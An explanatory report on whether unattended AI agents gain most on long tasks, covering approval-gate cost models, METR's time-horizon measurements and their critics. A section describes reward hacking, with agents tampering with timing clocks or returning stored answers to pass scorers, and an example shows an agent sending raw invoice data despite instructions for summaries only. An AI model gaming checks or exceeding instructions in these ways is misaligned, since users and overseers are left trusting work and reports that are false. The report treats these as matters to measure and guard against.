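# Task length and the value of AI autonomy

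## The claim that autonomy pays mostly on long tasks

In an AI agent, a large language model, which is a program trained on text, works through a task in repeated steps. It acts, for example by writing code or issuing a command, then reads the result and acts again. Agents repair software, search the web, fill in forms and draft reports. Their builders must decide how much a person takes part during the work. An agent can run unattended until it judges the job finished, or it can stop along the way and wait for permission. A builder can also skip the agent, ask the model one question and leave the rest to a person.

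According to a common hypothesis, running AI unattended has most of its advantage on long tasks with many steps, and more restrained designs lose little on short ones. This sounds close to common sense, but it combines several claims that could each be wrong independently, and people who agree with it may mean different things by it.

### One job, three designs

A developer might maintain a booking website whose confirmation emails show appointments in the server's time zone instead of the customer's. A skilled person who knows the code would need about ten minutes to fix this.

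The developer can fix the fault in a few minutes with an autonomous, gated or single-call design. With an autonomous design, she types a sentence describing the fault. The agent finds the function that formats the email, changes it and runs the tests, and she reads a change of a few lines. With a gated design, the agent does the same work but stops for her approval before it edits the file, before it runs the tests and before it saves the change to the shared code. Three approvals at twenty seconds each add a minute. With a single-call design, she finds the function herself, pastes it into a chat window, pastes the answer back and runs the tests.

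Now suppose the whole site has to handle time zones, which is an eight-hour project. The database stores times without a zone, so the existing bookings need converting, and the calendar, reminders and invoices all read those times. The autonomous agent takes a description of the project and returns a finished set of changes. The gated agent, asking at the same rate as before, needs 144 approvals, and the developer has to stay near the screen to give them. With single calls, she has to split the project into dozens of questions, choose their order and carry each answer into the next one by hand, so she still does much of the planning.

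The counts are invented, but real agents do stop to ask for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to do so by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged in March 2026 that this default kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

The designs differ in who picks the next step and whether a person must permit it. Guides for builders mostly deal with who picks. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes "workflows", in which ordinary code fixes the path and calls the model along it, from "agents", in which the model directs its own process. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) draws much the same line, and doesn't count simple chatbots as agents because the model in them does not control the workflow. This report counts both a chat window and a short fixed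 workflow as single-call designs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats permission as the designer's free choice. It describes one research agent with a fixed model, tools and request, and varies only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A gated design is closest to the approver level and an autonomous one to the observer level.

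Other writers use "autonomous" in a stronger sense. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, lists a top level at which a system performs all tasks without oversight, and notes that most agents fall short of full autonomy. Here, an autonomous design only has to get from request to finish without human approval. It may have few tools, an automatic filter may block some of its actions, and a person may inspect the result.

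### What the premium measures

The autonomy premium is the extra value that an autonomous design gives over a gated or single-call design built on the same model, for the same task. The model must be the same because comparing this year's unattended agent with last year's chat assistant would count the model's improvement as a benefit of autonomy.

The instructions have to match as well. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) ran the same twelve tasks with brief, vague prompts and again with prompts that named the exact files and formats. The agent passed 24 of 49 checkpoints with the vague prompts and 34 with the detailed ones, at similar cost. The benchmark labels the vague condition "high autonomy", but the two conditions differed in how much a person had written beforehand, and a careless reader could easily attribute the gap in results to the absence of approvals.

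The value of autonomy can be measured by success rate, by elapsed time from the request to a usable result, and by human time, which includes writing the request, approving, reviewing and repairing. A design can improve one of these and worsen another. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), agents attempted video-game-style crafting tasks and could ask a human expert for help after a set number of failures. Raising that number from one to three cut the human share of the work on a stone pickaxe from nearly 30% to 10%. Raising it too far hurt success on tasks with several stages, because the agent could get into a state from which it could not recover alone.

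The value of saving elapsed time varies most. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners with 86 deployed systems. Two thirds of the systems with a reported limit could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. For them, a delay at an approval gate may matter very little, provided the approver's own time is not worth much. So the premium depends on how a firm values an hour of the developer's attention against a later delivery or a botched project, and two firms running the same agent could reasonably disagree about that.

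### Five premises

Spelled out, the hypothesis needs all of the following.

1. In a gated design, human involvement grows with the number of steps.
2. On short tasks, a single call or a few approvals reach nearly the same result as an unattended run.
3. On long tasks, neither approval gates nor a person who splits the work into pieces can recover what the autonomous agent achieves.
4. The time a skilled person needs is a fair measure of the length that matters.
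5. Agents are reliable enough on long tasks for unattended work to be usable.

Premise 1 fits a design in which the agent asks for approval before every action. Usage data suggest that people avoid this burden before it grows large. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one command) on the simplest tasks, and in 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls tended to report human involvement where there was none. The premise is also weaker when approvals are less frequent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of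 work and a person then reviews all of it. Involvement then grows with the number of units, which may be far smaller than the number of steps.

Premise 2 is supported by advice from people who build these systems. *Building effective agents* says that one well-prepared model call is usually enough for many applications, and OpenAI's guide warns that ordinary deterministic software may be enough. Neither uses task length as the criterion. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or fix the path in advance. Sending two thousand invoices is a long but entirely predictable task, while finding out why one invoice is wrong may be quick but unpredictable. Long tasks probably tend to be less predictable, which alone could make length look like the reason autonomy helps.

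Premise 3 is the most open to challenge, because a person in the loop brings knowledge as well as delay. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested one model, GPT-4.1, on coding and research tasks with varying degrees of human participation. Average results improved when the user volunteered relevant information at a set point, though not evenly across tasks. An agent working alone doesn't get that information, so the premise holds only if going without it does less harm than the interruptions would. Practice in 2025 favoured keeping humans involved. Pan and colleagues report that 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and that teams deliberately gave up capability for control. In the same survey, 83% of those who compared alternatives preferred agents, but the alternatives were ordinary software and human labour, so the result doesn't show whether gated or ungated agents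 are better.

Premises 1 and 4 are hard to combine because the number of approvals depends on the number of steps, while the hypothesis is about hours. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures complexity by counting the finest-grained steps in a workflow. By that measure, fixing a bug is a small task even if it takes an hour of thought to find the one line to edit. Hours can substitute for steps only if the number of steps per hour is roughly the same across different kinds of work.

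Whether premise 5 holds depends heavily on the kind of work. On the phone-app tasks in *APPSim-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded 44% of the time when the task needed up to five steps and 14% of the time when it needed more than ten. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the longer tasks, at 33%, although at least one of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, now has a successor. Agents can handle much longer tasks in software. Anthropic quotes an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That success rate may or may not be high enough to leave an agent unsupervised.

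### Minutes saved and share saved

In the booking site example, dropping the developer's approvals alone saves one minute on the ten-minute fix and 48 minutes on the eight-hour project. The saving is 48 times larger on the long task, but it is 10% of the task in both cases. People who think autonomy is valuable mostly on long tasks and people who think length is irrelevant could both cite these numbers. Much of the dispute comes from measuring the benefit in these two different ways.

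For a fixed volume of work, the total saving depends on the share of time saved. A developer with eight hours of work to hand over saves 48 minutes whether it comes as one project or as 48 small fixes. The minutes saved per task matter when a single task has to be considered on its own, for instance when a run has to finish overnight and nobody is awake to approve anything.

The share can rise with length simply because unattended runs have a fixed overhead. Suppose an unattended run needs a more careful brief, which takes five extra minutes whatever the size of the job. For a task of *T* minutes, the premium in human time is then 0.1*T* − 5 minutes, and its share of the task is 0.1 − 5/*T*. The premium is −4 minutes on the ten-minute fix, zero on a fifty-minute task and 43 minutes on the 480-minute project, about 9% of its length. As tasks get longer, the share approaches 10%. For it to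 keep rising, something else has to get worse with length. Each approval might take longer because the reviewer has more history to recall, or the pieces of a split project might stop fitting together. The share can also fall if unattended runs go wrong more often as they lengthen.

Elapsed time gives another reason to keep the two senses apart. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern applies Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of those decisions. This argument does not depend on task length. If the booking agent works five times as fast as a person, the fix takes two minutes and the project takes 96. Approvals add one minute and 48 minutes, so removing them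 speeds up both jobs by a factor of 1.5. With a model twice as fast, the factor rises to 2 for both. The relative premium can therefore grow year by year because models get faster, and people who see agents take on longer tasks over the same years might well attribute the growth to task length.

### What hangs on it for safety

The case for limiting autonomy rests on risk. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that risks to people rise with the control a user gives up, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It also lists restricting an agent to a short planning horizon as one way to make it less dangerous, which in effect limits task length. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator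 GiveWell, made an older version of the case, which Gwern quotes at length and disputes. Karnofsky observed that software can work out the best action and display it, as a route planner does, without carrying it out.

If the hypothesis is right, limits of this sort make little difference to most short work. The developer with the faulty email loses a minute. On the time-zone project, each action depends on the result of the last, so the same separation between proposing and doing has to be repeated many times, and the lost time adds up.

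The pressure to remove human oversight grows too. Gwern expects markets and armed forces to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is unstable, because it becomes privately rational for firms to deploy work that nobody has verified. In a RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) modelled one world where AI only assists workers and another where agents replace them. Annual growth between 2025 and 2045 averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with agents. The model assumes the safety problems are solved and ties the assistive economy to human population growth, so a large part of the gap follows from its assumptions. The result suggests how big the incentive to use agents could be, but it doesn't show which tasks that incentive comes from.

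In August 2026 Anthropic replaced human approval with an automated check as the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives safety reasons for the change, and also the practical reason that models can now run for hours on large tasks. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. Business customers who adopted the new mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though they had chosen to switch and may already have been keener users. Yet by Anthropic's own count earlier in the year, the median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A default applies to short and long tasks alike, so demand for autonomy on long tasks can remove approval steps from short ones, where they are least burdensome.

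Anthropic also opposes rules that would require a human to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. A company that sells agents has an interest in that conclusion, but critics of autonomy also doubt the value of constant approval. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues warn that it tires people into approving without looking, and that long use of automation weakens the skills a reviewer needs. They prefer fewer stops, placed where human judgement matters, and firm limits on what the agent may do on its own. If a few such stops in an eight-hour project preserve most of the benefit of autonomy, limits can remain practical as tasks get longer.

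## What task length means and how fast it has grown

The time-zone project counts as an eight-hour task because a skilled person would need eight hours for it. An agent might finish it in one hour or twelve, and might take forty steps or four hundred. It will also read and write tokens, the word fragments that models process and their suppliers charge for. Any of these four quantities could measure the task's length, and each matters to a different part of the argument about autonomy. Human time is what a successful agent saves, clock time is how long users wait, steps are what approval gates interrupt, and tokens are what firms pay for. The well-known charts of agents taking on increasingly long tasks show only human time.

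### One task, four lengths

Suppose the developer of the booking website has three more jobs, each of which would take her two hours. One customer's invoice shows the wrong total, and nobody knows why. The nightly report runs too slowly. And 200 help pages need a small change of wording, which would take her 36 seconds a page. Her agent spends fifteen seconds on each step, not counting time spent waiting for programs to run, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of its work.

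| Job | Human time | Steps | Agent's clock time | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the wrong invoice | 2 hours | 20 | 5 minutes | 210,000 |
| Speed up the nightly report | 2 hours | 20 | 5 hours 5 minutes | 210,000 |
| Reword 200 help pages | 2 hours | 200 | 50 minutes | 20.1 million |

The numbers are invented, but they diverge for reasons that apply to real tasks. On the nightly report, the developer would think for an hour and make two half-hour trial runs, while the agent thinks for five minutes and makes ten such runs. Tokens diverge from steps because a model keeps no memory between calls, so a simple scaffold resends the whole record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model has read 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* steps, and ten times as many steps require nearly a hundred times as much reading. Practical scaffolds shorten the record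 or store parts of it, which reduces this effect.

The help pages are an unusual two-hour task because nothing learned on one page helps with the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the help pages are a 36-second task done 200 times. The developer could run them as 200 separate jobs, which would reduce the tokens the model reads from 20 million to 200,000. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

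A two-hour time horizon means that METR expects an agent to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run unattended, and the run may last five minutes or all night. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. The 45-second median that Anthropic reported for uninterrupted work in Claude Code is elapsed time, so it doesn't conflict with a horizon of many hours.

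If the gated design requires one approval per step, a new model that needs half as many steps for the same eight-hour project also needs half as many approvals, although the task is as long as before in human time.

### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's method requires a set of tasks, the time a human takes to do each one, and a record of which ones an agent can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The researchers wrote the other 66 tasks, none longer than 30 seconds, because early models could do nothing harder.

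At the short end, a person takes three seconds to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data between two formats, with the rules worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator thirty times faster by writing code for graphics chips. A program scores every attempt, so each task needs a result that a program can check.

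To get the human times, the researchers hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asked them to work as fast as they could. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

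The agent gets the same instructions and works alone. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task; METR now runs each agent six times, with a limit on time and tokens for each run. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is a level that the human testers reached.

The researchers then fit a curve to the results, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other. The curve is

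S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and S is one half, whatever the value of *b*. To find the horizon for another success rate *p*, the formula can be turned round to give *t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*b*). The 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*).

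If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, the ratio between them is five, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. At the 80% horizon, (1/5)^*b* must equal 1/4, so *b* is about 0.86. For the eight-hour time-zone project, *t*/*h* is 4 and 4^0.86 is about 3.3, so the predicted success rate is 1/4.3, or 23%. For a ten-minute task, the same curve gives 89%.

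These percentages are averages over many tasks of one length, so they describe any single task poorly. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured the same tendency across 26 AI systems. If runs were independent, all of one system's attempts at a task should have the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time. So a developer whose agent has just failed the time-zone project should expect less from a second try than the curve suggests.

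### When an agent passes without doing the work

An agent can fool an automatic scorer, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might alter the clock that times it or return a stored copy of the expected answer. METR searches the runs for signs of reward hacking by hand and with language models and keywords. Several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

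Their decision can change a horizon substantially. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on four-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 50, fails in 35, and passes by cheating in 15. For simplicity, assume that these runs alone determine the horizon and that *b* is 0.86, as before.

| Treatment of the 15 cheating runs | Success rate at four hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 4 hours |
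| Leave them out | 59% | about 6 hours |
| Count them as successes | 65% | about 8 hours |

Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense for a person who hands over a job, because they want the job done. Leaving the run out is reasonable when measuring ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly and the run doesn't show whether it could. Counting it as a success is the hardest to defend, though this happens by default when nobody checks for cheating. For measuring the value of unattended work, counting these runs as failures seems right, because a developer who reads only the test results afterwards would accept those 15 runs as finished work.

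The choice also affects growth rates if newer models cheat more often or hide it better. Reviewers can only rescore the cheating they find. Better task design helps. When METR revised its suite, it removed or rewrote some of the tasks that were easy to cheat on.

### The growth in horizons

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They already suspected that growth had sped up since 2024. Extending the long-run line, they expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

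In early 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. On the new suite, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The old suite gave 165 days for the same period and mostly the same models. For models since 2024 alone, the new suite gives a doubling time of 89 days. A horizon grows about 3.4-fold in a year if it doubles every 207 days, sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

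Part of this acceleration came from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models themselves did not change. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The difference between 165 and 131 days is a fair indication of how much the choice of tasks alone can change the result.

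| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
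| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's release of the new suite. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current figures may differ slightly. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 was halfway to that figure, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

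The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite was running out of tasks that the model could not do. Of the 19 tasks that take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Estimating the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it, and few remained beyond it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

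A month later METR (2026) ran a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and estimating their task lengths on the older suite requires extrapolation. From 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every 131 days gives about 60 hours by early December, and a doubling every 89 days gives about 127 hours.

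METR's next revision came in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on abilities that matter for AI research. The new suite adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, while models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement. The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, which is hard to avoid because timing several skilled people on a weeks-long task would be expensive and many of them would fail.

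### Is human time a fair measure?

Premise 4 is that the time a skilled person needs for a task is a fair measure of the length that matters. METR's data support this. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. They also warned that tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for models.

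Nguyen and Fithian examined at which task lengths the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI holds. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and used item-response theory, the statistical method used in standardised exams to estimate a question's difficulty from who gets it right. They gave each of the 228 tasks a difficulty score based largely on which of the 26 systems had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between two and thirty minutes, so a 25-minute task in this suite is hardly harder for an AI than a three-minute one.

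This makes some past progress look bigger than it was. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all twelve of their measures, with most of the gain coming from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two approaches nearly agree for the strongest models, so the recent figures in the table would change little.

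The flat stretch matters more for the hypothesis about autonomy, which compares short tasks with long ones. Many everyday requests to a coding agent probably fall between two and thirty minutes. Within that range, human time is of little use for predicting whether an unattended agent will succeed, so a firm that let agents run alone on ten-minute tasks but not on twenty-five-minute ones would have almost no basis for the distinction. Human time does predict a difference in success between half-hour and five-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the steady rise should continue past the current 30-hour limit, and they note that human time predicted AI success poorly in some other kinds of work.

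They also plotted each system's ability score without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of growing general ability in software even where its hours shouldn't be taken literally.

How long a task takes depends greatly on who does it. METR's testers are new to each task, and METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, the booking-site developer's ten-minute fix to code she knows could count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours on METR's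 scale, and Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes could be 18 to 64 minutes of her time. A firm deciding whether to let an agent run alone would usually otherwise give the work to someone like her.

This gap may partly explain a much harsher criticism. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, he put the benchmark horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is Naam's own reconstruction from an index that combines many benchmarks, not a METR measurement. If the companies counted the time of staff who know their projects, familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which would still leave a gap of at least sevenfold.

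Messier work could explain part of the rest. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but performance on both improved at a similar rate. Naam disputes this for real research. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months at one company is limited evidence against six years of tests, though the tests all use tasks that a program can score.

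The human times contain errors even for METR's own tasks and testers. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, an expert supplied the time for 29% of the tasks because the timings were missing or unusable. The problem is worst for long tasks, as METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Claude Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours before counting other sources of error. METR uses only people's successful attempts. Accounting for the failed ones raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because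 a person giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that.

The two results differ because multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. At 131 days per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the whole trend line by about five months. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler names one that the public data cannot rule out, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. Correcting for that would increase the times for the longest tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the published figure.

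Human time also makes less sense as a measure for longer tasks. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas a month-long project often goes faster when people share it. Very few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as finding a simple bug. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. With 200 people, the help pages would take 36 seconds, but the invoice would probably still take close to two hours.

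## How the cost of approvals grows with the number of steps

Premise 1, that human involvement grows with the number of steps, clearly holds for a gated design that requires approval before every step. It is less clear how much worse the delay gets proportionally as tasks get longer, or whether other gating rules cause the same growth.

### A ceiling on the slowdown

Let *s* be the fixed time for writing the request and reviewing the result, *a* the agent's time per step, *w* the wait for each approval and *n* the number of steps. An unattended run takes *s* + *na*. A run with a gate at every step takes *s* + *n*(*a* + *w*). The gates add *nw*, which doubles whenever the number of steps doubles. The gated time divided by the unattended time is

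1 + *nw*/(*s* + *na*)

On very long runs, *s* hardly matters, and the ratio approaches but never exceeds 1 + *w*/*a*. If *s* is 10 minutes, *a* is 30 seconds and *w* is one minute, that limit is 3.

| Steps | Unattended | Gate at every step | Time added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.4 |
| 20 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.0 |
| 200 | 110 minutes | 310 minutes | 200 minutes | 2.8 |
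| 2,000 | 1,010 minutes | 3,010 minutes | 2,000 minutes | 3.0 |

The ratio is halfway to its ceiling at 20 steps, where the agent's working time equals the set-up and review time. Beyond that, extra steps add many minutes but change the ratio little. The proportional delay is almost the same for a 2,000-step run as for a 200-step run. The shorter run has a smaller proportional delay only because the ten fixed minutes of set-up and review make up more of its total time.

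The ratio for human time has no such ceiling in this model. An unattended run takes ten minutes of the developer's time regardless of its length. A gated run takes at least *s* + *nw*, which is 210 minutes at 200 steps, or 21 times as much. In practice a bigger result takes longer to review, which would limit the ratio. If the final review grew by six seconds per step, the ratio would stay below 11, still far above 3. So a developer who counts her own attention has a stronger reason to drop the gates on long tasks than one who counts only the time to delivery.

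One minute per approval is a high estimate for a reviewer already at the screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 960 requests from a simulated agent. The median decision took 16 seconds when the prompt gave a short description of the action, and 39 seconds when it also gave the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Those who had to approve all 18 actions spent a total of 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per action. With 30-second steps, these approval times would put the ceiling between 1.3 and 2.3.

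### What could break the ceiling

The ceiling assumes that a reviewer is always available and that every approval takes the same amount of time. Suppose the developer starts the 200-step run at 3 pm and goes home at 6 pm. Unattended, the run finishes at 4:50 pm. With an approval at every step, it still has 130 minutes left when she leaves. It stops at the next request, resumes when she returns at 9 am, and finishes at 11:10 am. The ratio of elapsed time with approvals to elapsed time without them is then 11. A five-step task started at the same time is unaffected because it finishes before she leaves.

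The approver's absence raises the limit but still doesn't remove it. If she is available for eight hours in every 24, a very long gated run advances for a third of the time, and the limit rises from 3 to 3 × 3 = 9. Counting weekends, with 40 working hours out of 168, it is about 12.6. Because short tasks usually fit inside the working day and long ones can't, her absence is a reason for the relative premium to grow with length, at least up to tasks that take several days.

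Reviewers can also be slow while nominally at work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones, possibly because backlogs grew. A single 3.9-hour wait delays a project as much as 234 one-minute approvals.

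Interruptions also take time from the reviewer's other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes on architecture or security work. A developer whose agent asks for approval every 30 seconds has no time to get back into other work, so she would stay at the screen, and the 200 steps would take 300 minutes of her time. If the agent asks only once every 20 steps, it works for ten minutes between requests. She loses about ten minutes per request, either waiting for the agent or getting back into her own work after an interruption. With the time she spends reviewing, ten approvals take about 110 minutes. Cutting the number of approvals by 95% therefore reduces her lost time by only 63%.

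The ratio could rise without a ceiling if the approver has to read a history that grows with each step. If each approval takes one extra second for every step so far, the five-step run takes 15 seconds longer. The 200-step run takes 335 minutes longer, or 645 minutes in total, which raises the ratio to 5.9. Total reading time grows with the square of the number of steps, so the ratio keeps rising.

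Reviewers need to reread the history to catch some kinds of error but not others. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. Each check took 38% less time when people had to consider only the latest steps. The paper's model treats a step as settled once a person has verified it, which keeps *w* from growing with the length of the whole run. Hossain and colleagues give an example where this fails. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who has forgotten where the file came from.

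In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only the short description and 32.5% when they saw the full log. They approved 24% when a display connected the relevant earlier steps in one statement, with a median decision time of 33 seconds, though the improvement over the log may be due to chance. Careful approvals can therefore get slower as the record lengthens, and reviewers who still decide quickly will miss some unsafe requests.

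Faster agents raise the ceiling by shrinking *a*, the Amdahl's law effect described earlier. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If all of a step's time were spent generating output, 30 seconds would become 12 and the ceiling would rise from 3 to 6. The ratio would increase mainly on long runs. It would go from 2.8 to 5 on 200 steps, but only from 1.4 to about 1.45 on five, because the ten minutes of set-up and review don't get any faster.

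### Gating rules that ask less often

Most gated designs don't need to stop the agent at every step. If a rule stops it at a fraction *g* of its steps, the ceiling is 1 + *gw*/*a*. Some rules don't depend on the number of steps. The table uses the earlier values and five minutes for reading a plan.

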